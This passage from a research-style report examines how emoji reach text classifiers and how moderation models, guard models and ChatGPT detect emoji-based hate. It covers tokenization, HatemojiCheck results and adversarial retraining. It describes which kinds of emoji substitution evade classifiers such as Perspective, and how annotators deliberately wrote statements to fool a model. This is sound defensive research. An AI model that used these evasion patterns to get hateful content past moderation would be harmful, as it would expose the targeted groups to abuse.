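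The researchers also dismissed all these changes as "interpretation noise", because each was smaller than 0.7. They took that threshold from the red heart, a clear emoji on which two people's ratings still differed by a little over 0.7 points on average. The threshold is too high, because an average over hundreds of ratings varies less by chance than two individuals' ratings differ. The confidence interval for the raised hands ran from 0.27 to 0.67, so text probably reduced disagreement about them by around a fifth. This objection doesn't overturn the main conclusion, because text also made another emoji more ambiguous.

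Context may still help with coded senses. Participants saw the tweets without the earlier conversation, and the researchers had removed any that mentioned another user or contained a hashtag, link or picture. Participants also rated how positive an emoji was, which is a different task from deciding whether a peach emoji refers to the fruit. The most relevant result may be the exception, Apple's old grinning face. Some people had read it as happy and others as hostile, and text significantly reduced disagreement between people who saw different drawings of the emoji. The researchers suggest that text might help when a reader has to choose between two clear senses, which is closer to the problem with the peach.

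### Senders who don't know what others see

A sender who knew that a smile would look like a snarl on another phone could choose a different emoji. Hillberg and colleagues advertised on Twitter to people who had recently posted an emoji, and 710 of them completed a survey about one of their own tweets. At first, 47% said the tweet would look exactly the same to everyone. After seeing how it looked on other devices, 25% said they hadn't known about the differences. The true share who didn't know is probably between the two, because some people knew but hadn't thought of it, and others may not have wanted to admit they didn't know.

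After seeing the versions side by side, 20% said they would have edited the tweet or not sent it, and most of the others were unconcerned. The 20% estimate fell to 17.7% when the researchers adjusted for how common each emoji is on Twitter. Among people who hadn't known about the differences, 33% said they would have edited the tweet or not sent it, compared with 16% of those who had known.

These answers to a hypothetical question came from people who chose to respond to an advertisement. The group was mostly female, and three quarters were aged 18 to 25. The researchers' extrapolation to more than 14 million regrettable tweets a day is therefore shaky. For a moderator, the awareness figures matter more, because a sender who didn't know that other drawings of the emoji existed can't have intended their effect.

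### Language, country and age

All the experiments above relied on people in the United States or users who wrote in English. Differences between communities are harder to measure because researchers usually infer them from the words around an emoji instead of asking people what they meant.

Some of this work suggests that emoji keep similar meanings across languages. Novak, Smailović and colleagues (2015), in *Sentiment of Emojis*, scored emoji by the sentiment of the tweets that contained them, in 13 languages. The scores were fairly stable across the languages, and the researchers thought a single ranking reasonable "at least for European languages". They acknowledge that languages with more tweets had more influence on the joint ranking, which makes those languages look closer to it. Sentiment also captures only part of an emoji's meaning. A rat emoji is negative whether it calls someone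 a traitor or calls them vermin for being Jewish.

Popularity is an even cruder measure. In an article on research into tweets across languages, IFLScience reported that Japanese and Finnish had the most similar patterns of emoji use, followed by French and Turkish. That doesn't show that Japanese and Finnish speakers mean the same things by their emoji. *Studying Cultural Differences in Emoji Usage across the East and the West* (Guntuku, Li and colleagues, 2019) compared China and Japan with the United States, Britain and Canada, looking at context and topic as well as frequency. It found both shared and culture-specific patterns.

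The most detailed recent comparison covers Turkish and English. For *Beyond words: emoji patterns in cross-cultural branding*, Tanaltay, Ozturkcan and Kasap (2026) collected about 8.1 million English and 735,000 Turkish posts from X, dated June 2016 to June 2021. The posts came from 33 global brands and users replying to them. Emoji appeared in 29% of the Turkish brand posts and 19% of the English ones, but in about 15% of users' replies in both languages. The two languages shared 128 of their 200 most popular emoji, and the lists grew more alike over the five years.

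The researchers then examined whether these shared favorites carried the same feelings. For each emoji, they counted how often it appeared in a post with words for happiness, surprise, fear, sadness, anger or disgust, and turned the counts into shares. Finally, they computed a distance between the Turkish and English shares, with zero meaning identical:

| Type of emoji | Average distance between Turkish and English |
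|---|---|
| Negative, such as the crying face | 0.21 |
| Positive, such as the red heart | 0.29 |
| Neutral, such as the thinking face | 0.37 |

In English, the red heart appeared mainly with words for happiness and surprise. In Turkish, it also appeared fairly often with words for sadness and disgust, perhaps because people sent hearts to support someone in difficulty.

Part of this difference may come from the method, because the researchers took their emotion words from separate Turkish and English dictionaries. If the Turkish list of sad words contained more everyday vocabulary, every Turkish emoji would look sadder. Such a bias wouldn't easily explain why neutral emoji diverged more than negative ones, so the ranking in the table is more trustworthy than the individual distances. The data also come from conversations with companies, where sexual and hateful codes are probably less common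 than among friends or in political arguments.

Readers may also interpret the same emoji differently. Tanaltay and colleagues cite research in which Westerners judged an emoji's happiness more by its mouth and East Asians more by its eyes. They also give the example of the thumbs-up, which is friendly in the United States but a crude insult in parts of the Middle East. A classifier that has learned only the American meaning would miss the insult.

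Emoji use also varies within a country. In a sample of 27,500 British tweets on trending topics, López-Rúa (2021, *Men and Women on Twitter*) found emoji in 14% of tweets about politics and 55% of tweets for socializing, such as jokes and greetings. A collection of political posts would therefore give a classifier few examples of how the same population uses emoji with friends. Emoji use may also vary by social network, but researchers have often studied only one network at a time. *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Emoji Semantics and Sentiment in Financial Social Media* (2026) identifies this gap in research on financial posts, which also mostly covers only one language.

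Evidence on age is more limited. Storey (2024), in *Study Shows People Read Emojis Differently*, reports that younger people interpreted emoji more accurately than older people, meaning that they more often chose the emotion the researchers had assigned to each face. The researchers labelled one smile "happy", although people don't always use it that way, and Chinese participants in particular may not. An answer that counted as a mistake could correctly describe how the participant's friends use the emoji.

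Herring and Dainas, in *Gender and Age Influences on Interpretation of Emoji Functions*, surveyed 519 English-speaking social media users about emoji in Facebook comments. Women and men generally interpreted the emoji similarly, while the type of emoji made a significant difference. Zhukova and Herring (2024), in *Benign or Toxic?*, examined whether people of different genders and generations perceive the same emoji messages as toxic. One baby boomer man responded to the message "Meet me at the park at 6pm, fool 💣" with "I must lead a sheltered life". His remark illustrates the risk of asking people to label a kind of message they have never encountered, though one remark can't establish a generational difference.

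### When annotators agree and are wrong

Developers usually have several people label each training example and treat agreement as a sign of quality. With emoji, agreement may show only that the annotators share a background. Suppose five annotators from one community label a message from another, and each independently has a 95% chance of reading the emoji as their own community does. Any two of them will agree about 90% of the time, and the majority will choose their community's meaning more than 99% of the time. If the emoji means something else in the sender's community, almost every label will be wrong, and adding annotators from the same community would only make the error look more certain.

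CyberWell reports that the monkey emoji is common in antisemitic posts in Arabic but rare in English ones. Reviewers who knew only English usage could therefore unanimously pass an Arabic reply that Arabic speakers would recognize as an insult to Jews. In a harmless example of the same problem, Częstochowska and colleagues found that emoji of Japanese origin were among the most ambiguous in their study, and they attribute this to their participants being American.

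Disagreement between annotators can be random noise, such as a slip or a careless guess. Asking the same person twice can reveal it. Miller and colleagues did this with the red heart in both experiments, and excluded people whose two ratings differed by more than a point. If annotators each repeat their own answers but still disagree with one another, carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

To find out whether two communities differ, a developer can adapt the comparison that Miller and colleagues made between drawings. Let D<sub>AB</sub> be the average gap between a rating from community A and one from community B, and let D<sub>AA</sub> and D<sub>BB</sub> be the average gaps within each community. Then

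excess = D<sub>AB</sub> − (D<sub>AA</sub> + D<sub>BB</sub>) / 2.

An excess near zero means that people disagree with outsiders about as much as they disagree with each other, so separate labels for the two communities would achieve little. A large excess suggests a real difference in usage. The 2016 experiment compared companies' emoji drawings rather than communities, and the excess averaged only 0.17, but that average hid a larger excess for the grinning face. Developers would therefore need to calculate the excess for each sign separately, with enough annotators from each community to rule out chance.

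Real differences in interpretation can also exist within a group. In the 2016 experiment, 54% of participants rated Microsoft's drawing of a laughing face with tightly closed eyes as positive and 44% as negative. Averaging the ratings would make the drawing seem fairly neutral, though almost nobody saw it that way, and a majority vote would discard nearly half of the answers. In such cases, developers could keep the full split instead of a single label. When annotators disagree because the message is too short to interpret, it is better to show them more of the conversation.

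Annotators' own screens can introduce errors too. Someone labelling old posts in 2019 would have seen a water pistol where the sender had chosen a handgun, and might have marked a threat from 2015 as a joke. To avoid this, a developer would have to show annotators the emoji as the sender or recipient saw it at the time.

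## What a text classifier receives when a message contains emoji

In the message "She just sent me a 🍑 last night", the peach reaches a text classifier as the code point U+1F351. Software converts that number into bytes, the bytes into one or more tokens, and the tokens into lists of numbers the model can process. The emoji's identity can be lost during these conversions. Even if it isn't, the model has to learn the emoji's coded meaning from training text.

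### From code point to tokens

A byte is a group of eight binary digits. UTF-8, the usual format for storing Unicode text, uses one byte for an ordinary English letter and four for most emoji. It puts the binary digits of the code point into the gaps of a fixed pattern:

11110xxx 10xxxxxx 10xxxxxx 10xxxxxx

The peach's digits are 000 011111 001101 010001, so its bytes are 11110000 10011111 10001101 10010001, which programmers shorten to F0 9F 8D 91. The eggplant's bytes are F0 9F 8D 86, and the pear's, F0 9F 8D 90, are even closer to the peach's. These similarities come from Unicode's numbering, not from slang.

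A token is a chunk of text that a language model handles as one unit, such as a word, part of a word or a single byte. A model's vocabulary, the set of tokens it can use, typically contains 50,000 to 200,000 of them, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models. Byte-pair encoding, the usual way to build a vocabulary, starts with single bytes. It repeatedly finds the two neighboring tokens that occur together most often in a large sample of text and adds the pair as a new token, until the vocabulary is full. An emoji that is common in the sample may end up as one token, while a rare one stays split into several.

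*When Smiley Turns Hostile* (2025) found that the tokenizers of GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B split over 97% of emoji into several tokens. The share would probably be lower if emoji were weighted by how often people use them, because popular emoji are the most likely to have their own tokens.

Emoji with skin tones need more tokens because they already consist of at least two characters. Li, Meka and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Skin, Digital Bias*, counted the tokens in four families of language models from 2024:

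| Model | Average tokens per skin-toned emoji | Range | Tokens for the skin tone alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.96 | 1–9 | 1 |
| Qwen 2 1.5B | 5.97 | 1–13 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | about 9.5 | 2–26 | 2, but 5 for the dark tone |
| Llama 3.2 | 10.05 | 3–19 | 3 |

The tokens of a split emoji still identify it when taken together. The model can learn the combination, as it learns long words made of several tokens, but it needs enough examples. Extra tokens also add a little computing time and cost. Li and colleagues didn't test guard models, but a guard built from one of the models they tested would normally keep its tokenizer and split emoji the same way.

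Newer tokenizers rarely break text down to single bytes. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) measured how often three current tokenizers do this to characters outside basic English text. In WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, these single bytes made up 0.09% of tokens for Alibaba's Qwen3.8 and 0.52% for the smaller MiniCPM5-2B. Emoji caused a quarter of the cases in that collection. These figures don't count emoji that a tokenizer splits into larger pieces, so they don't contradict the 97%.

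### From tokens to vectors

Each token has an embedding, the same kind of vector as those behind the maps of escort ads. In a modern classifier, however, it is only the starting point, because each layer of the model mixes in information from the surrounding tokens. In simplified form, the new vector at position i is

h′<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> a<sub>ij</sub> W h<sub>j</sub>.

Here h<sub>j</sub> is the current vector at position j, W is a grid of learned numbers, and a<sub>ij</sub> is the weight that position i gives to position j. The model computes these weights from the vectors, and they add up to 1. Words about orchards and ripeness change the vector at the peach emoji's position in a different direction than flirtatious words do, so the same embedding can lead to different scores.

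An emoji broken into bytes starts with less useful embeddings. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a typical byte of this kind appeared hundreds of millions of times in training, if Qwen3.8's training data was as large as its predecessor's. But it appeared mostly as a fragment of rare Chinese characters, so its embedding mainly reflects those characters. The later layers must use the neighboring tokens to determine that the fragment belongs to an emoji, and which one.

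### Deleting, naming or keeping the emoji

Developers often alter a text before the tokenizer processes it. They have three main options for the peach:

| Treatment | Text that the model receives | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the emoji | She just sent me a last night | Both senses, and any sign of which emoji it was |
| Replace it with its name | She just sent me a peach last night | The difference between the emoji and the word |
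| Keep it | She just sent me a 🍑 last night | Nothing yet, but the model needs training examples of the emoji |

Researchers long deleted emoji as a routine cleaning step, even in work on hate speech. *Explaining Hate Speech Classification with Model Agnostic Methods* (2023) removed all emoji before training its classifier, though it kept hashtags because they contributed to the meaning of sentences. Some software deletes emoji by default. *Assessing Emoji Use in Modern Text Processing Tools* (Shoeb and de Melo, 2021) ran common text tools on 100 tweets and found that the Gensim library discarded every emoji along with the punctuation. The spaCy library correctly separated the emoji in all 40 tweets without skin tones or joined emoji, but in none of the 60 that had them.

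Deleting emoji is most clearly harmful when the emoji is what makes a message hateful. *HATEMOJI* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) includes test sentences such as a neutral statement that the writer's new manager is a woman, followed by an emoji expressing disgust. Without the emoji, the hateful version is identical to the neutral one.

Replacing an emoji with its name lets a model use what it has learned about an ordinary word, which helps if the emoji is rare. But the name "peach" may be misleading, because few of the tweets in Emojipedia's 2016 sample used the emoji for the fruit, while the word probably refers to the fruit much more often. A model can recover the coded sense from the name only if its training text also used the name in that sense. Similarly, Kirk and colleagues report that Twitter users commonly used one emoji to mean Muslims, although its official description is only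 a person wearing a turban.

The set of embeddings called emoji2vec shows the approach at its purest. As Li and colleagues explain, it builds each emoji's vector by adding up the vectors of the words in its official description:

v(emoji) = Σ v(word).

It uses no examples of people writing with emoji, so the peach emoji can get a sexual sense only through the vectors for the words that describe it.

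A less extreme method is to convert emoji to names in the training text as well. BERTweet, a language model trained on 850 million English tweets, turns a crying face into ":crying_face:" both during training and afterwards. The colons distinguish the emoji's name from ordinary words, and the model can learn from tweets how people use the emoji. In principle, that includes the peach's coded meaning.

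Li and colleagues also tested how closely language models' own vectors for emoji match those for their names. They ran each emoji and each name through a model separately and computed

distance = 1 − cos(v<sub>emoji</sub>, v<sub>name</sub>).

A distance of 0 means that the two vectors point in the same direction, and 1 means that they are unrelated by this measure. For emoji without skin tones, the average distance ranged from 0.61 in Gemma 2 9B to 1.00 in Qwen 2 1.5B, so swapping an emoji for its name can change the model's input considerably. But part of the distance may reflect the format rather than the meaning, because each vector came from the last token of an isolated text, and for many emoji that token is only a fragment.

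Keeping an emoji in the text helps only if the classifier's vocabulary can represent it. BERT, a 2018 language model that many text classifiers build on, has 30,522 tokens, none of them emoji, according to Li and colleagues. Its tokenizer replaces a peach emoji with the same unknown-text marker it would use for an eggplant. If no space separates the emoji from the word before it, the marker replaces that word too.

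Learned tokens can also carry unwanted associations. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate positive from negative vectors, then applied it to emoji of people in various roles. Each emoji had six versions, the default and five skin tones, so each version would receive about 17% of the negative score if skin tone made no difference. In Gemma 2 2B the shares ranged from 16% to 18%, but in Qwen 2 1.5B the default version received 36%, the dark one 30%, and each of the others 6% to 12%. A safety classifier that relied on such vectors might score the same message differently depending on the emoji's skin tone.

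### What the comparisons show

A test that isolated the effect of emoji treatment would train the same model on the same messages three times, keeping the emoji, deleting them, or replacing them with words. Published comparisons usually change other things too. *SMTCE* (2022), a set of tests for Vietnamese, replaced emoji with Vietnamese words and reached an F1 of 64.4% at identifying emotions, 4.66 points above an earlier baseline. It calls deletion harmful for this task, but a different model could account for some of the gain. Researchers on Arabic hate speech have tried all three treatments. *AlexU-AIC at Arabic Hate Speech 2022* (2022) kept emoji as an important feature, and notes that two earlier systems deleted them and a third replaced them with Arabic descriptions.

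Kirk and colleagues compared replacing emoji with their names and keeping the emoji over three rounds of training on emoji-based hate. They used BERTweet for the names and DeBERTa, a model of almost the same size, for the emoji. In each round they trained four versions of each model, repeating the newest examples 1, 5, 10 or 100 times. DeBERTa did significantly better every time, even though its original training text, mostly Wikipedia, books and web pages, probably contained few emoji. The researchers conclude that names don't substantially help, but acknowledge that other differences between the models may explain the result. They trained each version only once, so chance may have affected individual scores.

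The 2022 version of Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, avoids a fixed vocabulary altogether. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, designed it to take raw bytes and learn how to group them. At each position i, the model considers blocks of one to four bytes, gives each block a score, and converts the scores into weights P<sub>b,i</sub> that add up to 1. It then combines the blocks:

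x<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>b=1..4</sub> P<sub>b,i</sub> X<sub>b,i</sub>,

where X<sub>b,i</sub> is the vector for the block of b bytes at that position. The four bytes of the peach can fit into one block if they line up with its boundaries. An earlier step that mixes neighboring bytes makes the alignment less important. Further training can change how the model groups bytes, whereas an ordinary tokenizer's vocabulary stays fixed.

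After extra training on Kirk and colleagues' examples, the larger version of this model classified 90.8% of their test sentences correctly, compared with 87.9% for Kirk and colleagues' own model and 86.8% for mT5, a multilingual model of similar size with ordinary tokens. Lees and colleagues suggest that the flexible grouping may explain the gain, but their model was also trained on a collection of 4.6 billion online comments and messages, and mT5 was not. Their BERT-style model with 200,000 ordinary tokens would have been a fairer comparison, since it was trained on the same collection and did slightly better on everyday English comments, but they left it out of the emoji test. Jigsaw launched the byte-based model for ten new languages in December 2021 and at first kept older models for English and the other existing languages.

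Freeman and colleagues built new vocabularies from adult service ads and trained BERT-style models on the ads from scratch. They tested how well the models could judge whether two ads came from the same source. The new models did better than BERT and two of its successors, even after those were trained further on the ads. General-purpose models without such training did worse than simple weighted word counts. The size of the new vocabularies, from about 15,000 to 46,000 tokens, made no significant difference, which suggests that familiarity with the ads mattered more. These results are weak evidence about moderation, because an advertiser's habit of decorating every ad with the same emoji helps to match the ads, whatever the emoji means.

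### Emoji that training data barely covers

A small number of good examples can help a lot. Kirk and colleagues' model had trained on hundreds of thousands of other texts but had an F1 of 0.49 on emoji-based hate. Training it on about 2,000 emoji examples raised that to 0.77. But their full collection of 5,912 examples contained only 1,082 of the 3,521 emoji that existed in September 2020, and many of those appeared rarely. For the missing emoji, the model had to rely on what it had learned from general text, where coded senses may be even rarer.

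The number of emoji has since grown to 3,953. Any tokenizer that can fall back on bytes can encode a new emoji, but a model trained before the emoji's release has no examples of its use. The official name helps here because it gives the literal meaning from the first day. It doesn't help when an old emoji acquires a new meaning, as the colored squares did under the video of Elon Musk's speech. The model's embeddings for the squares reflect earlier uses. Chatbots' safety training may have gaps too. *Are LLMs Safe Beyond Text* (Gopinadh, 2026) found that four older open models differed in how consistently they refused harmful requests containing emoji, though the test included no plain-text versions for comparison.

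Messages that consist only of emoji are especially difficult to classify. Deleting the emoji leaves an empty text, and replacing them with their names leaves a list of nouns such as "rat" with no sentence around them. Keeping the emoji preserves the input, but the model has no surrounding words to help it adjust their vectors. A system that chooses a classifier based on a message's language also can't reliably detect the language from emoji alone. A single multilingual model, like the one Lees and colleagues built, avoids that step.

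Even a multilingual model may have learned mostly from English. Lees and colleagues used 38 million labelled comments, heavily skewed towards English, and Kirk and colleagues' emoji examples are all in English. In some languages, some tokenizers also split characters in the words around an emoji into single bytes. Zhang and colleagues found that these bytes make up 0.2% of Qwen3.8's tokens for Arabic text and 22% of MiniCPM5-2B's. For Amharic, the figures are 45% and 89%. A guard model built on MiniCPM5-2B would therefore have to piece together most Amharic words from bytes before it could use them to interpret the emoji.

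## How well classifiers detect hate expressed with emoji

A classifier can misjudge a message even when it receives the emoji intact. The most detailed evidence comes from HatemojiCheck, a hate speech detection test that Kirk and colleagues built in 2021. Classifiers of that time often missed hateful statements in which an emoji replaced a key word, and they flagged many friendly statements about minorities. Training on a few thousand new examples helped a model catch most of the missed hate but reduced its false positives much less.

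### What HatemojiCheck contains

HatemojiCheck contains 3,930 short English statements, each labeled "hateful" or "not hateful". The labels follow a United Nations definition of hate speech as an attack on people because of their religion, race, gender or another part of their identity. The targets are women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people and Muslims. All 2,126 original statements are hateful and contain emoji. The other 1,804 are slightly edited versions of them, and about 70% of these edited versions are not hateful.

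The design comes from software engineering, where testers often check one function of a program at a time. An earlier test, HateCheck, applied this approach to 29 features of written hate speech but left out emoji. To learn how people used emoji to express hate, Kirk and colleagues searched Twitter over two weeks in April 2021 for combinations of potentially hateful emoji and words. They then sorted a sample of 3,295 tweets into categories.

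They divided hateful uses of emoji into seven kinds. An emoji can replace a violent verb, the name of a group, or an insulting description, and some statements combine two of these. People also make a neutral statement hateful by adding a negative emoji, or add a positive emoji to a statement that is already hateful. An emoji can also replace letters or part of a word, often in a slur.

The researchers wrote 88 templates with blanks for the group and the emoji. For violent verbs, for example, ten templates with five emoji and six groups gave 10 × 5 × 6 = 300 statements. They then edited the templates in three ways:

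- In 902 statements, they reversed the sentiment, for instance by changing "hate" to "love" or by objecting to a slur instead of using it.
- In 314 statements, they replaced the group with a target that the definition of hate doesn't protect, such as accountants, spiders or pizza.
- In 588 statements, they removed the emoji or put words in its place.

A mild example is "My new manager is a woman", which is hateful when followed by a disgusted face and friendly when followed by 👍. The two versions form a contrast pair, meaning two nearly identical items with different correct labels. A classifier that reacted only to the word "woman" would give both versions the same label and get one wrong.

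Three annotators labelled every statement. They disagreed about 289 statements or marked them as unrealistic, and the researchers replaced 119 of these. Agreement on the final set was 0.85 on a scale called Randolph's kappa, which corrects for chance. With two possible labels,

κ = (P − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5),

where P is the share of cases in which two annotators agree. A kappa of 0.85 therefore means that they agreed about 92.5% of the time. Even on statements that the researchers had designed to be clear, trained people did not always give the same answer, so a classifier's score shouldn't be expected to reach 100%.

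### What Perspective got wrong

Kirk and colleagues tested the version of Perspective available at the time, using its score for identity attacks and a threshold of 0.5. It labelled 68.9% of the statements correctly, including 70.6% of the hateful ones and 65.3% of the non-hateful ones. That is only slightly better than labelling every statement hateful, which would be correct for 67.5% of them.

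Two BERT classifiers did worse, with 58% and 55%. Each was trained on a public collection of labelled tweets. Based on the researchers' percentages, one collection had only about 100 hateful tweets with emoji and the other about 700. BERT also replaces emoji with an unknown-text marker, so these models couldn't have learned much from even those examples.

Perspective's overall score hides large differences between the kinds of emoji use:

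| Use of the emoji | Hateful statements | Accuracy on hateful statements | Accuracy on versions with reversed sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces a violent verb | 300 | 94% | 20% |
| Replaces the name of a group | 120 | 14% | 100% |
| Replaces an insulting description | 260 | 92% | 25% |
| Two replacements | 288 | 0% | 100% |
| Negative emoji after a neutral statement | 288 | 73% | 47% |
| Positive emoji after a hateful statement | 440 | 93% | 44% |
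| Replaces letters or part of a word | 430 | 59% | 57% |

When an emoji replaced a violent verb, Perspective caught nearly all the threats, but it also flagged 80% of the versions in which a respectful gesture replaced the violent emoji. When an emoji replaced the group's name, Perspective missed most of the hate and flagged none of the loving versions. The group's written name apparently affected the score much more than the emoji did.

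The neutral statements support this explanation. Perspective flagged 73% of them when a negative emoji followed, but it also flagged about 65% of similar statements with no emoji, such as "My new manager is a woman". Perspective would therefore have given most of the same correct answers if it had ignored the emoji. A test without edited versions would have counted these answers as successful detection, even though Perspective may not have recognized the hate.

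### The accuracy lost when emoji replace words

To separate trouble with emoji from trouble with hate speech in general, Kirk and colleagues calculated what they call the emoji difference. Written as a loss, it is

emoji difference = A<sub>words</sub> − A<sub>emoji</sub>,

where A<sub>emoji</sub> is the accuracy on the original statements and A<sub>words</sub> is the accuracy on the versions without emoji. For Perspective, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 66.4%, a difference of 16 points.

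The researchers also tested a DeBERTa model trained on large collections of written hate speech. It scored 95.6% on HateCheck, which has no emoji, but only 77.9% on HatemojiCheck. Its emoji difference was 22 points, larger than Perspective's, even though it scored higher on both tests. Perspective's accuracy had less room to fall because it made more mistakes on plain text.

These averages understate the problem because they include neutral statements with a negative emoji, whose correct label changes from "hateful" to "not hateful" when the emoji is removed. The researchers don't calculate a separate difference for these statements because the comparison wouldn't be fair. With these statements excluded from both averages, the published accuracies imply a difference of about 22 points for Perspective and 26 for the DeBERTa model.

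Even the corrected figure averages very different results. Perspective lost no points when a positive emoji followed a hateful statement, but lost 96 points when emoji replaced two parts of the statement. To know how an emoji would affect its classifier, a platform would need the result for the way that emoji is used.

### Retraining a model on its own mistakes

Kirk and colleagues then tried to repair the DeBERTa model. Ten trained annotators spent three weeks writing examples that it would misjudge, with one round of work each week:

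1. An annotator wrote a realistic statement with at least one emoji, trying to make the current model label it wrongly.
2. Two other annotators checked the correct label, and an expert settled disagreements.
3. An annotator made a small change that reversed the correct label, either by swapping the emoji or by editing the words around it.
4. At the end of the week, the researchers added most of the new examples to the training data, retrained the model, and gave the annotators the new version to beat.

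This is a form of adversarial training, in which a model learns from examples that people or programs designed to make it fail. The reversed versions discourage shortcuts. If every training example with a rat emoji were hateful, the model could learn to flag the emoji wherever it appeared.

Retraining on a narrow problem can also make a model worse at its original task. To guard against this, the researchers compared several retrained candidates each week and chose the one with the highest

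score = 0.5 A<sub>earlier</sub> + 0.5 A<sub>new</sub>,

where A<sub>earlier</sub> is the accuracy on test examples from all previous rounds, including four rounds of text-only hate, and A<sub>new</sub> is the accuracy on examples from the latest round.

The three rounds produced HatemojiBuild, a collection of 5,912 examples, half of them hateful. In the first week, the model misclassified more than 60% of the annotators' original statements. That share fell by 24 percentage points in the second week and by only one more in the third. The annotators also moved from simple substitutions towards irony and mockery.

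Scores on HatemojiCheck improved in a similar pattern, with nearly all of the gain coming from the first round:

| | Perspective | DeBERTa before | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all statements | 68.9% | 77.9% | 87.9% | 86.7% | 87.1% |
| Accuracy on hateful statements | 70.6% | 77.0% | 90.5% | 87.6% | 89.6% |
| Accuracy on statements that are not hateful | 65.3% | 79.9% | 82.5% | 84.9% | 82.0% |
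| Emoji difference as published | 16 points | 22 points | 4 points | 8 points | 3 points |
| Emoji difference without the neutral statements | 22 points | 26 points | 11 points | 14 points | 9 points |

The last row is calculated from the published accuracies. By this measure, retraining removed roughly half to two thirds of the loss, rather than nearly all of it. The model also kept its ability to detect written hate, scoring 95.5% to 96.6% on HateCheck after retraining.

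Retraining did less to reduce false positives. After the third round, the model still flagged 18% of the non-hateful statements, compared with 20% before retraining. It did learn to tell some contrast pairs apart. When a heart replaced an insult, the final model was right 93% of the time, compared with 25% for Perspective. But all three retrained versions flagged more than half of the plain neutral statements, such as those about new managers. This may be because every example in HatemojiBuild contains an emoji, so the new training data included no neutral sentences without one.

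The benefits also varied between groups of people. One fairness measure divides the share of statements a model flags for the least-flagged group by the share for the most-flagged group, so a score of 1 means the model flags every group at the same rate. Perspective scored 0.67, while the DeBERTa model scored 0.90 before retraining and 0.83 in its final version. Retraining made the DeBERTa model more accurate for every group, but its flags became somewhat less evenly distributed.

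The improvement from 78% to 87% probably overstates how much the models would improve on unfamiliar material. The same research team designed the test and the training exercise, using what it had learned from Twitter for both. On a held-out portion of HatemojiBuild, which annotators wrote freely instead of filling in templates, the retrained models classified only 74% to 76% of statements correctly. Those statements were unusually hard, though, because the annotators were trying to fool earlier versions of the same model.

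HatemojiBuild later helped other developers. After extra training on it, the smaller version of Lees and colleagues' byte-based model scored 90.0% on HatemojiCheck, almost matching the larger version at less than half the size. These results are for specially trained research models, not the Perspective service that customers used. Perspective API stopped accepting new usage requests after February 2026, so researchers who don't already have access cannot test the live service before it closes.

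### ChatGPT in 2023

A general-purpose language model can attempt the same task without special training. Das, Pandey and Mukherjee (2023) tested this in *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* by giving all of HatemojiCheck to gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. In the prompt, they gave a definition of hate speech with a list of protected characteristics and asked for a yes or no. They set the model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero.

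The results by kind of use imply an overall accuracy of about 85%, close to that of the retrained DeBERTa models:

| Use of the emoji | Hateful | Reversed sentiment | Unprotected target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces a violent verb | 98.3% | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| Replaces the name of a group | 97.5% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| Replaces an insulting description | 99.6% | 90.0% | 92.5% |
| Two replacements | 74.0% | 100% | 84.8% |
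| Negative emoji after a neutral statement | 85.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Positive emoji after a hateful statement | 63.9% | 95.5% | 89.2% |
| Replaces letters or part of a word | 100% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

ChatGPT recognized 97.5% of the hateful statements in which an emoji replaced the name of a group. These statements were Perspective's biggest weakness, and it recognized only 14% of them. ChatGPT also labelled 96.7% of the plain neutral statements correctly, so it wasn't flagging every mention of a minority.

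ChatGPT detected 98.9% of openly hateful statements without an emoji, but only 63.9% when a cheerful one followed. Perspective had scored the same with and without the emoji, but it had also flagged more than half of the friendly versions. Its high score therefore came partly from insensitivity to the emoji, while ChatGPT seems to have given the emoji too much weight.

The lowest score for reversed sentiment, 51.6%, is for statements that object to people who use a slur. ChatGPT labelled nearly half of these statements as hate, a mistake that could get people punished for opposing abuse. Emoji were probably not the main cause, because the same model also made this kind of mistake on the English version of HateCheck, which contains no emoji. There it correctly labelled only 41.0% of statements that quoted hate to condemn it, and 59.6% of those that condemned it without a quotation.

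HatemojiCheck contains 430 objections to slurs, a third of its non-hateful statements, so this weakness has a large effect on ChatGPT's overall false positive rate. The rate would have been considerably lower on a test set with fewer such objections.

Whether some of the other apparent mistakes count as mistakes depends on the rule being applied. ChatGPT labelled 60% of violent statements about bigots and similar targets as hate speech. That is wrong under the researchers' definition, because bigots are not a protected group. A platform might still want to remove such a statement as a threat, even if it isn't hate speech.

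### Guard models and the lack of recent scores

Guard models usually apply a broader rule than a hate speech classifier, which makes their results harder to compare. Bassani and Sanchez (2024), in *GuardBench*, tested 13 models and configurations on 40 collections of safe and unsafe text. One collection, named "Hatemoji Check", contains 593 items, not the 3,930 in the original HatemojiCheck. The held-out portion of HatemojiBuild is also 593 items, so the scores are probably for the annotators' free-written statements.

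The best result was an F1 of 0.898, from a version of Llama Guard that other researchers had retrained with a permissive policy. The original Llama Guard scored 0.862. Its successor, Llama Guard 2, scored only 0.788, although the two were almost equal on HateCheck. The worst result was 0.376, from Toxic Chat T5, a small guard model.

F1 scores need a baseline here as well. About 52% of the items are unsafe, so a program that flagged everything would have a precision of 0.52 and a recall of 1, giving

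F1 = (2 × 0.52 × 1) / (0.52 + 1) = 0.68.

Five of the 13 entries scored below that, and four of those were older classifiers trained to moderate online comments or detect hate, not to guard chatbots.

Bassani and Sanchez also ran Mistral 7B, a general-purpose language model, with two moderation policies in its prompt. Its F1 on the emoji collection was 0.780 with the policy its developer recommended and 0.853 with one written for another guard. A guard's score can therefore depend on the wording of its instructions as well as its ability to interpret emoji.

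All these models are old by late-2026 standards, and newer evaluations provide little information about emoji. A limited search found no separate scores on either Hatemoji collection for language models or guards released in 2025 or 2026. The search was not thorough enough to show whether results exist for commercial services or for tests in other languages.

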